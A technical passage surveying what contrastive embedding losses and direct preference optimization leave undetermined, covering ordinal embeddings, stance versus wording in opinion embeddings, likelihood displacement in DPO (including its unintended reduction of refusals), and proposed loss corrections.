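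### Two separate clusters

The theorem requires a connected region. Ellenberg and Jain give an example without one, in which half of the points lie on a line between −0.1 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. If we move the second half 1,000 units to the right, every triplet comparison stays the same. Points in the same cluster are still closer to each other than to the other cluster, and each point still ranks the members of the other cluster in the same order.

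We can also stretch the second cluster to three times its width without changing which distance is larger in any triplet. Both distances in a triplet start from the same item, so no triplet compares a distance inside one cluster with a distance inside the other.

Ellenberg and Jain imagine a list of words, half colours and half animals. People reliably say that red is more like blue than like bird. An embedding of the words also implies that bird is, say, ten times as far from red as blue is, and nobody has made that judgement. Ellenberg and Jain think we should not expect a method to supply such numbers.

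The same problem arises for values of different kinds. Suppose an embedding contains opinions about lying and opinions about farm animals, and two people are 0.2 apart on lying and 0.1 apart on animals. If the labellers' triplets resemble those in the two-cluster example, we can triple all distances among the opinions about animals and the embedding will fit the data as well as before. But the two people now disagree more about animals than about lying. To compare the two scales, labellers would have to say whether two opinions about lying are further apart than two opinions about animals. Ellenberg and Jain note that people find such questions harder than triplets.

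The counterexample is for points on a line, and more dimensions can remove the freedom. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, study points on a sphere, which is where embeddings lie when engineers scale every vector to length 1. On an ordinary sphere or one of higher dimension, all triplets together fix the layout up to rotation and reflection, even if the points are dense only in one small patch. An item far from the patch ranks the items inside it by closeness, and each comparison in this ranking shows on which side of a plane the distant item lies. Enough planes leave only one possible position. (On a circle one patch is not enough. Halving every angle squeezes a half circle into a quarter circle and changes no triplet.)

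This result relies on people's judgments about questions such as whether "bird" is more like "red" or "blue". If people answer at random or not at all, the distant items have no fixed position.

Noisy verdicts could in principle be used to estimate the distance between clusters. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) assumes that the chance of each answer depends on the difference between two squared distances. With the logistic function, a labeller at 0 would judge a neighbour at 0.1 closer than an item at 1 about 73% of the time. The labeller would be practically certain whether the second item was at 11 or at 1,001. Noise therefore helps only when the clusters are close enough for people to make mistakes, and the same limit applies to preferences that are close to certain.

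### What InfoNCE estimates

InfoNCE trains a network to pick out one matching item, the positive, from among several others, the negatives. Suppose the positive for an item $x$ comes from a distribution $p(y \mid x)$, and the negatives come from the overall distribution $p(y)$. Given the candidates, the chance that a particular $y$ is the positive is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$. The loss is lowest when the network predicts these chances correctly, which requires

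$$\frac{\mathrm{sim}(x,y)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + c(x).$$

If $y$ makes up 1% of all items but 3% of the positives for $x$, the logarithm of the ratio, $\ln 3$, is about 1.10. Statisticians call this logarithm the pointwise mutual information (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*). It measures how much more often two items occur together than they would by chance, so its meaning depends on how developers choose the positives. If they pair texts on the same topic, a high similarity means a shared topic, even when the texts take opposite sides.

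The constant $c(x)$ is the counterpart of a reward model's prompt offset, but an embedding can remove most of this freedom. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, consider a version of InfoNCE in which a positive weight $w_{ij}$ states how strongly items $i$ and $j$ should match. If $s_{ij}$ is the learned similarity divided by the temperature, then at the lowest possible loss

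$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{w_{ij}} = \frac{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}.$$

The right side does not depend on $j$, so the left side depends only on $i$. The left side also stays the same if $i$ and $j$ swap, so it must equal the same constant $c$ for all items, which gives $s_{ij} = \log w_{ij} + c$. A reward model does not have this symmetry, because a prompt and an answer cannot swap roles.

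The last constant is also fixed if the similarity is minus the squared distance and there are enough points. Adding the same amount to the squared distance between every pair of $n$ points generally takes about $n$ dimensions, and an embedding has far fewer dimensions than points. Vock and colleagues prove that if some layout in $q$ dimensions has the target distances and there are more than $2q+3$ points, the best embedding is unique up to rotation, reflection and shift. A weight of $e^{-1}$ then means a distance of 1, and a weight of $e^{-4}$ means a distance of 2.

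Many systems give pairs of items from different classes a weight of zero, which leaves the arrangement of the classes undetermined again. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the loss keeps falling as the classes move apart, however they are arranged. Vock and colleagues prove that very different layouts can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss, much as in the example of the colours and the animals.

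On a sphere, the points cannot move apart forever. The best layout is unique up to rotation and reflection, but it depends on class sizes. In a test with ten classes ranging in size from 1 to 10 units, small classes ended up closer to each other than large classes did. If the classes were opinions, two rare opinions would look more alike than two common ones only because few people held them. Replacing the zeros with a weight of $e^{-1}$ restored equal spacing.

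The embedding also needs enough dimensions. Vock and colleagues trained one on images of handwritten digits, with weights that combined the digit, the thickness of the line and its slant. The ideal layout needs 11 dimensions. With only two, the distances within each digit were nearly right (0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), but the layout as a whole was not (0.46).

### When positives vary too little

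In most applications nobody knows the right distances in advance, and developers hope that the embedding will recover the factors that produced the data. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study when this happens in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. In their model, the factors form a point $z$ drawn uniformly from a sphere, and an unknown process turns $z$ into an observation such as an image. The network then maps the observation to a point $h(z)$ on a sphere of the same dimension. The positives come from points $\tilde z$ near $z$, drawn with probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa z^{\top}\tilde z}$.

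With unlimited data and negatives, the loss is lowest when the network's predicted distribution of positives matches the true one. If the temperature $\tau$ is $1/\kappa$, this means that

$$h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z) = z^{\top}\tilde z.$$

The network therefore preserves all angles and distances, and $h$ must be a rotation or reflection of the true factors. This makes every distance in the embedding meaningful, even though the individual coordinates are not. By contrast, the loss of a Bradley-Terry reward model fixes only one dimension of the model's representation.

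The result requires that an item's positives can come from anywhere on the sphere, even if distant ones are rare. Zaliaduonis and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It concerns the choice of positives, unlike the condition of the same name for a language model's output vectors. In practice, positives usually share something. For example, two crops of one photograph show the same animal, and two paraphrases express the same opinion.

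Let $z = (u, v)$, where positives always share $u$ but can differ in $v$. The loss is then lower for a distorted embedding than for the true one. Take $z = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and a positive $\tilde z = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which share the first entry and have a similarity of 0.36. If the network shrinks the last two entries by 10% and rescales the vectors to length 1, the similarity rises to 0.41. Shrinking $v$ slightly brings positives closer together while making the points as a whole only a little less evenly spread. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that some map of this kind has a lower loss than any rotation or reflection.

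They also tried a corrected loss, whose negatives share $u$ with the anchor (the item that the others are compared with). Rotations and reflections minimize this loss, but so do other maps. For instance, the network can rotate $v$ by a different angle for each value of $u$, because the loss never compares items with different values of $u$. For the same reason, comparisons within a single prompt do not determine the offsets between prompts.

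The theory was tested by training small networks on artificial data with three-dimensional factors. The table gives the share of variation in the factors that a linear map can recover from the embedding, where 1 means full recovery.

| How the data arise from the factors | Positives vary fully | One factor constant | The same, corrected loss | The same, specially designed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
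| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Separately rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |

In the first row, the network receives the factors themselves and only has to copy them, but it still fails when one factor is constant among positives. The last column uses networks built to invert the process that made the data. They succeed because they can represent few distorted maps, so the architecture rules out distortions that the loss would allow. For real images or texts, nobody knows the process well enough to build such a network.

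Zaliaduonis and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on real images. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used each embedding to classify the pictures. Networks designed for images did better than a general-purpose one, and the difference grew when the positive pairs no longer included different crops of the same picture.

### Separate encoders for two kinds of item

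Systems that match images with captions train one network for images and another for captions, and the two sets of points can occupy different regions even when the matching is good. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the negatives, which are the mismatched pairs. The loss pushes an image away from captions that do not belong to it, so regions crowded with captions repel images in general, and regions crowded with images repel captions. When a single network embeds all items, the corresponding force only spreads the points out among the well-matched positions.

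They measured the gap in several versions of OpenCLIP, an open image and caption model, and found that models with similar matching accuracy could have quite different gaps. In a second experiment, they replaced some captions with captions of other images from the same category. Replacing more captions made the matching worse and widened the gap. A distance between an image and a caption is therefore not comparable with a distance between two captions, and the same could be true of people and policies if separate networks embed them.

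### Agreement or shared wording?

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), Blair, Procaccia and Tambe ask whether the distance between two embedded texts tracks agreement in values. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants in a public debate write statements and vote on each other's. With a suitable embedding, the organisers could group participants by opinion or estimate how someone would vote on a statement they never saw. Both uses assume that people approve of statements close to their own.

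Standard text embeddings are trained mainly on tasks such as search, which reward closeness in topic. In one of the paper's examples, a participant writes that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A second text keeps the wording but reverses the position, and a third defends the original position in different words. Sentence-T5-XL, a widely used embedding model, gives the reversed text a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the agreeing text 0.82.

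Blair and colleagues describe the problem by splitting each embedding $\psi$, a vector of length 1, into two parts at right angles. $\psi_S$ carries stance and values, and $\psi_\perp$ carries everything else, such as wording and style. For a participant's own text $a$, a preferred statement $p$ and a less preferred one $n$, the difference between the two cosine similarities is

$$\underbrace{\psi_S(a)^{\top}\big(\psi_S(p)-\psi_S(n)\big)}_{\Delta_S} + \underbrace{\psi_\perp(a)^{\top}\big(\psi_\perp(p)-\psi_\perp(n)\big)}_{\Delta_T}.$$

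If participants vote by distance in the stance part alone, with Bradley-Terry noise, cosine similarity has two faults. It includes the wording margin $\Delta_T$, which has nothing to do with preference, and it omits a term for the lengths of the two statements' stance parts.

Suppose an embedding has one entry for stance and one for wording, and the participant's text is at $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the preferred statement is also at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the other is at $(-0.6, -0.8)$, stance contributes $\Delta_S = 0.72$ to the difference in cosine similarity and wording contributes $\Delta_T = 1.28$. Cosine similarity ranks the pair correctly, and it would do so even if the embedding ignored stance. If the preferred statement is instead at $(0.6, -0.8)$ and the other is at $(-0.6, 0.8)$, $\Delta_S$ is still 0.72 but $\Delta_T$ is −1.28, so cosine similarity ranks the pair incorrectly. As long as people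 who agree also write alike, votes cannot distinguish an embedding of stance from an embedding of wording.

The paper's data come from 11 deliberations on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage, with 1,462 participants and 1,458,991 triplets. One deliberation, in Bowling Green, supplies 93% of the triplets, so the main results average over the deliberations instead of pooling them. Four of the other deliberations have fewer than 20 participants each.

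On these natural triplets, cosine similarity does better than chance. To separate stance from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' texts into 875 hard triplets. In each, one statement keeps the stance but changes the wording, and the other keeps the wording but reverses the stance.

| Embedding model | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
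| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the last three models are systematically wrong. Blair and colleagues infer that the success on natural triplets comes "almost entirely" from features such as wording. The test doesn't support so strong a claim, because the hard triplets set wording against stance as strongly as possible. They show which has more influence when the two conflict, but not how much each contributes when they agree. In the example above, where they agree, stance supplied 0.72 of a total of 2.

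### Training on hard triplets

Blair and colleagues then used hard triplets as training data. Suppose a score weights the wording margin by $\lambda$, so the total margin is $\Delta_S + \lambda\Delta_T$. Ordinary cosine similarity has $\lambda = 1$. They prove that if, whatever the stance parts are, the wording margin favours the wrong statement on average, then the Bradley-Terry loss is lower for every $0 \le \lambda < 1$ than at $\lambda = 1$. This is because the loss is convex in $\lambda$ and already rising at $\lambda = 0$.

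If the loss is rising with the weight $\lambda$ at zero, making the weight negative lowers the loss further. In the example with $\Delta_S = 0.72$ and $\Delta_T = -1.28$, the loss is 1.01 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.40 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.13 at $\lambda = -1$. Hard triplets therefore reward a model for treating similar wording as a sign of disagreement. Blair and colleagues stop training early to avoid this. Natural triplets push the weight up and hard triplets push it below zero, so whether it ends at the desired value of zero depends on when training stops.

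Their main run used 750 invented triplets on political and social issues and took 46 steps. None of the triplets came from the 11 deliberations.

| Embedding model | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

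Two of the four models still get most hard triplets wrong. The gains on real votes are small and uneven. For Sentence-T5-XL, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.4% on Brexit but fell on three datasets, with the largest drop on universal basic income, from 69.2% to 61.9%. Among 442 test participants, predictions improved for 52% and got worse for 31%. GPT-4o classified a sample of the remaining errors and attributed 61% to misleading wording. It attributed another 21% to participants writing too little to reveal a preference, which a better embedding cannot fix.

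The choice of comparisons mattered much more than the choice of loss. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with InfoNCE changed average accuracy on natural triplets from 68.7% to 68.6%. With invented triplets in which the agreeing statement also shared the wording, accuracy was 67.0% on natural triplets and 59.3% on hard ones.

### Learning the stance part from votes

When participants have already voted on a topic, developers can leave the embedding as it is and learn which part of it matters. Blair and colleagues fit a matrix $L$ that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, and predict that a participant with text $a$ values a statement $x$ at

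$$U(a,x) = -\big\|L^{\top}\psi(a) - L^{\top}\psi(x)\big\|^2.$$

They fit a separate $L$ for each deliberation and tested it on other participants. Average accuracy was 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, although the fitting used no hard triplets. The original embedding therefore already contained the stance, but cosine similarity gave it too little weight. About 50 labelled triplets on a topic were enough to do better than the general training on hard triplets.

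The votes determine $L$ at most up to a rotation or reflection of the 20 numbers, which leaves every distance the same. They also leave open the form of the score:

| Score | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, one projection for both texts | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Distance, separate projections for participant and statement | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product, one projection | 77.9% | 73.3% |
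| Distance, one projection, embedding already trained on hard triplets | 78.0% | 87.4% |

All four scores predict real votes about equally well, but their accuracy on hard triplets differs by up to 14 percentage points. Blair and colleagues suggest that a projection fitted to votes picks up some directions that reflect wording, because wording helps predict votes in ordinary data. Someone who judged the scores only by held-out votes would have no reason to prefer the last one.

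The votes also give little information about absolute distances, because each participant's values can all shift by the same amount without changing their order, as can a prompt's scores. The same distance might mean approval for one person and rejection for another. As an indirect check, Blair and colleagues compared similarities with ratings from 0 to 6 in three surveys. In one survey on abortion, the rank correlation was 0.42 for the original embedding, 0.54 after training on hard triplets and 0.72 with the projection. In a survey on chatbots, the corresponding correlations were 0.25, 0.39 and 0.33.

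The improvement in grouping participants was slight. Blair and colleagues clustered the participants in three Remesh debates and measured how much more often people approved of comments from their own cluster than of comments from other clusters. The difference was 5.6 percentage points with the original embedding, 6.7 after training on hard triplets and 6.6 with the projection. The projection's advantage over the original could be due to chance.

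## What does direct preference optimization leave free?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself. A reward model can raise one answer's score without changing any others, but a policy's probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt must sum to 1. If DPO makes both answers in a comparison less likely, other answers must become more likely, and the loss does not determine which ones.

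### From the reward to a log ratio

In the two-stage method that DPO replaces, developers fit a reward $r$ and then train a policy $\pi$ to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Under the best policy $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

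To see that this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at $\pi^*$.

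Rafailov and colleagues used the same expression in 2023 to remove the reward model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) retraces their argument. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels like any other prompt offset. The difference in reward is then $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss.

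The substitution doesn't rule out any policy. Any policy that gives every answer a positive probability is the best one for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The penalty for moving away from the reference model affects the loss only through the constant $\beta$ and the log ratios of the two answers in each comparison.

### An answer nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Let $\beta = 1$. Of the labellers who compare A with B, 80% prefer A, and nobody compares C with anything. The loss is lowest when A's implied reward exceeds B's by the log-odds, $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$. Since A and B started out equally probable, this only requires A to be four times as probable as B.

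| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy P | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Reward implied by P | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Policy Q | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Reward implied by Q | −0.69 | −2.08 | 1.32 |

P and Q both have the lowest possible loss. P moves probability from B to A and leaves C alone, as the developer presumably intended. Q halves the probability of A, the preferred answer, and moves most of the total probability to C.

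Multiplying the probabilities of A and B by the same factor turns P into Q and adds the same constant to both implied rewards. If the constant applied to all three answers, it would be a harmless prompt offset. Here it applies only to the two judged answers, and C's probability changes to keep the total at 1.

Comparing A with C would distinguish P from Q, because P predicts that 62% of labellers prefer A to C and Q predicts 12%. If comparisons linked all the answers to a prompt, they would fix every log ratio up to one shared constant, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would fix the constant. Unlimited data with full coverage would therefore determine the policy completely, but nearly all of a language model's possible answers, like C, are left out of the comparisons.

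The problem is worse with the usual data, which contain only one verdict per pair. If that verdict favors A over B, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.01, B 0.00001 and C about 0.99 then has a much lower loss than P.

A reward model trained on the same comparisons also has no direct evidence about C, but in the two-stage method the policy generates answers during training. If it begins to produce C, the reward model scores C, and the penalty reflects the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is 0.15 for P and 0.75 for Q. DPO training evaluates only the answers in the dataset, so it never computes the reward or the penalty for C.

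Pipano and colleagues make the second half of this point exact by proving that the DPO loss can also be derived from a penalty that covers only the judged answers. In that version of the problem, if some unjudged answer has a reward at least as high as all the judged ones, the best policy reduces every judged answer to at most $1/e$, about 37%, of its reference probability. If C's reward equals A's in the example, the best policy is roughly 0.15, 0.04 and 0.82, again with A four times as probable as B. Because the loss is the same, this shows that DPO's loss permits such policies, but not that training finds them.

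### How training lowers the preferred answer

By 2024, several groups had noticed that DPO often makes both answers in a comparison less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement, explained how it arises, and showed that it can produce the opposite of the intended behaviour.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model sets each token's probability using the product of its final activation vector $h$ with the token's output vector $W_y$. If the two answers in a comparison are single tokens, the DPO loss pushes $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Every other token $z$ then gains or loses according to the product of $W_z$ with that difference.

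For example, suppose the output vectors are $(1, 1)$ for "Yes", $(-1, 1)$ for "No" and $(-2, 0)$ for "Never". Someone prefers "No" to "Never". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives $(1, 1)$, which is also the vector for "Yes". The table shows what happens as training adds this difference to $h$ while the output vectors stay fixed.

| Activation vector $h$ | Yes | No | Never |
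|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 2)$, at the start | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| $(0, 3)$ | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| $(1, 4)$ | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |

The loss falls at each step because "No" becomes more probable relative to "Never". But because both words express disagreement, subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of that shared meaning and leaves a vector that points towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They gave each model a statement and asked whether it agreed, using one-token answers. They first trained each model on the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The figures are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts.

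| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
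| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

A large drop in the preferred answer's probability can be harmless, as when Llama-3-8B shifted probability from "Yes" to "yes". The harmful cases came from pairs of answers with similar meanings. Researchers had previously attributed the drop to limited model capacity or to conflicts between many training examples, but neither explanation applies to training on one prompt with one-token answers.

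For longer answers, the activation vectors along the way matter too. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the activation vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues measure the risk of displacement by

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w^{\top}H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the preferred answers lost probability, and in low-scoring groups the preferred answers gained. Counting how many characters differ between the two answers did not predict the effect. Neither did comparing only the last activation vectors.

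### Training a model to refuse less

The most worrying result comes from an attempt to make two assistants, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from each model for every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used a judge model to identify the refusals. They labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each assistant with DPO on its own answers.

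The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on unseen prompts were similar. The data contained no example in which compliance was preferred to refusal.

Both assistants already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Such a pair is like one that prefers "No" to "Never". The label only marks which refusal is better worded, yet training on these pairs made refusals in general less likely. Refusals also became less likely when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

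Their remedy is to train only on pairs whose answers differ enough. They scored the pairs with a length-corrected CHES score, since longer rejected answers otherwise tend to get higher scores, and kept the 5% with the lowest scores. Refusal rates then rose. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less.

The filter discards almost all the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. A dataset with more varied answers, written by many models and labelled by people, caused no displacement even without a filter. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Displacement is unusually risky for refusals, because the alternatives to a refusal include the answers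 the developer wants to prevent.

### Where the probability goes

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a condition that covers answers of any length. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. After one small training step on a comparison, the preferred answer's probability changes in proportion to

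$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w^{\top}g_l.$$

The first term comes from raising the likelihood of the preferred answer and the second from lowering that of the rejected one. If the two answers are similar, lowering the rejected answer's likelihood also lowers the preferred answer's, and the sum can be negative. The CHES score has the same form, with the sign reversed and sums of activations in place of gradients. In a run with a small Qwen model, the preferred answers at first became slightly more likely and then became less likely, and the sign of this expression changed accordingly.

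Jian and colleagues also argue that the lost probability flows mainly to the answer that was already most likely. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to compute $11 \times 12$, sampled 500 answers, and ran DPO with five correct answers as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected. They left the model's most likely answer out of both sets. Training made the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely. The experiment covers only one question and one small model, and the preferred answers did not lose probability in it. The analysis by Razin and colleagues suggests a weaker rule, in which an answer's gain depends on both its starting probability and the direction of its output vectors.

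### Changing the loss

The freedom in the three-answer example comes from multiplying the probabilities of both judged answers by the same factor, so one can remove it by treating the two answers differently in the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's log ratio by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

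Multiplying both probabilities by a factor $s$ now changes the difference inside the brackets by $(1-f)\,\beta\log s$, which is zero in ordinary DPO. With $f = 0.95$, the difference is 1.34 for policy P and 1.28 for policy Q, so P has a slightly lower loss than Q when the verdict is for A. With $f$ above 1, the loss falls when both answers become less likely by the same factor. Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

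The change has a cost, because a smaller $f$ also weakens the pressure to separate the two answers. With low values of $f$, the trained models ranked fewer test pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend values close to 1. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, the results were uneven:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
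| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The best setting differs between the two models, and Llama's score drops by 0.3 between $f = 0.9$ and $f = 0.95$, so much of the variation may be noise. The effect on the preferred answers is much clearer. On unseen pairs, their perplexity was 19.0 after DPO (an average probability of about 5% per token) and 4.5 with $f = 0.95$ (about 22%).

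Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead. They replace the KL divergence with

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is now a function. The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, and this is where the figure of 37% comes from. They prove that resistance to displacement requires a function whose lowest point is at 1 or above. Their choice, $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, has its lowest point at 1. It is not convex (its curve does not bend upwards everywhere), and earlier work had considered only convex functions. In the resulting loss, called SquaredPO, an answer that has become $t$ times as probable has an implied reward of $\beta(\log t)/t$ instead of $\beta\log t$. The implied reward drops steeply when an answer loses probability,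 so smaller changes are enough to fit a comparison.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as Pipano and colleagues acknowledge, and the three-answer example shows why. With $\beta = 1$ and 80% of labellers preferring A, SquaredPO's loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, but it is equally low at about 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65, so C can still gain probability at A's expense. The new loss also limits how much a preferred answer can gain, because the implied reward peaks when an answer has become $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable and then falls.

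In their main experiment they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, for up to four passes over the data. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the untrained model:

| Passes over the data | Wins, SquaredPO | Wins, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that DPO did with longer training, but its summaries were hardly better than the untrained model's. After one pass, the two methods were nearly equal on general benchmarks. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass of DPO, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for their own loss, which may put SquaredPO at a disadvantage.

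### How deep does the change go?

The loss also does not determine how a network produces its new probabilities. A model could fit the comparisons by adding one fixed vector to its last activations or by reorganising many layers. Researchers disagree about which of these DPO does in practice.

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, conclude that "DPO teaches models how to act, not what to believe". They start from the fact that the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals the dot product of the final activations with the difference between the tokens' output vectors, so the loss pushes the activations along that difference, as in the example with "No" and "Never". They argue that these pushes add up to roughly one direction shared by all prompts and leave the rest of the network's structure largely unchanged.

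To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two general datasets of assistant conversations. They recorded the final-layer activations for new prompts before and after training and computed the average shift. Individual shifts pointed almost the same way as the average, with cosines mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. When they split all the shifts into perpendicular directions, the second-strongest direction was less than a tenth as strong as the first. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations nearly restored the original behaviour, and adding it to the original model's activations made it behave more like the trained one.

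These results support a shared direction in the final layer, but the rest of the conclusion goes beyond what was measured. A cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 leaves 8 to 15% of a shift's squared length in other directions, and a small component can matter for particular prompts. The reversal test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes its output directly from the final activations. Restoring those activations therefore restores the output, whatever happened in earlier layers. The experiments also measured activations, toxicity, and ratings of how helpful or truthful the answers were, not beliefs.

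The identity is also too narrow to support the argument. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) note in *MetaSteer* that it is exact only for a choice between two tokens after the same text. For longer answers, it holds only at the first token where they differ, because after that the preceding texts are different. It does not imply that different token pairs share a direction. In the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", preferring "No" to "Never" pushes along $(1, 1)$, while preferring "No" to "Yes" pushes along $(-2, 0)$. The cosine between these directions is −0.71, even though "No" is preferred in both cases. The shared direction in *D-STEER* is therefore an empirical finding about particular data.

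Jafari and colleagues also trained models with the DPO loss, but on data covering many styles and topics, with the desired one named in the prompt. They trained only small matrices added to the attention layers. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift in activations with a direction from a standard linear method, which subtracts activations without the concept from activations with it. The two agreed well for changes that affect a whole text, such as its language or format, and less well for changes that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. As they note, low agreement does not rule out some other fixed direction for a concept.

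Their results fit one part of Raina and colleagues' claim. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than one percentage point in every model, so this training left most factual knowledge usable. But they froze the original weights and trained only the small matrices, which may have made larger changes harder to produce than in full training.

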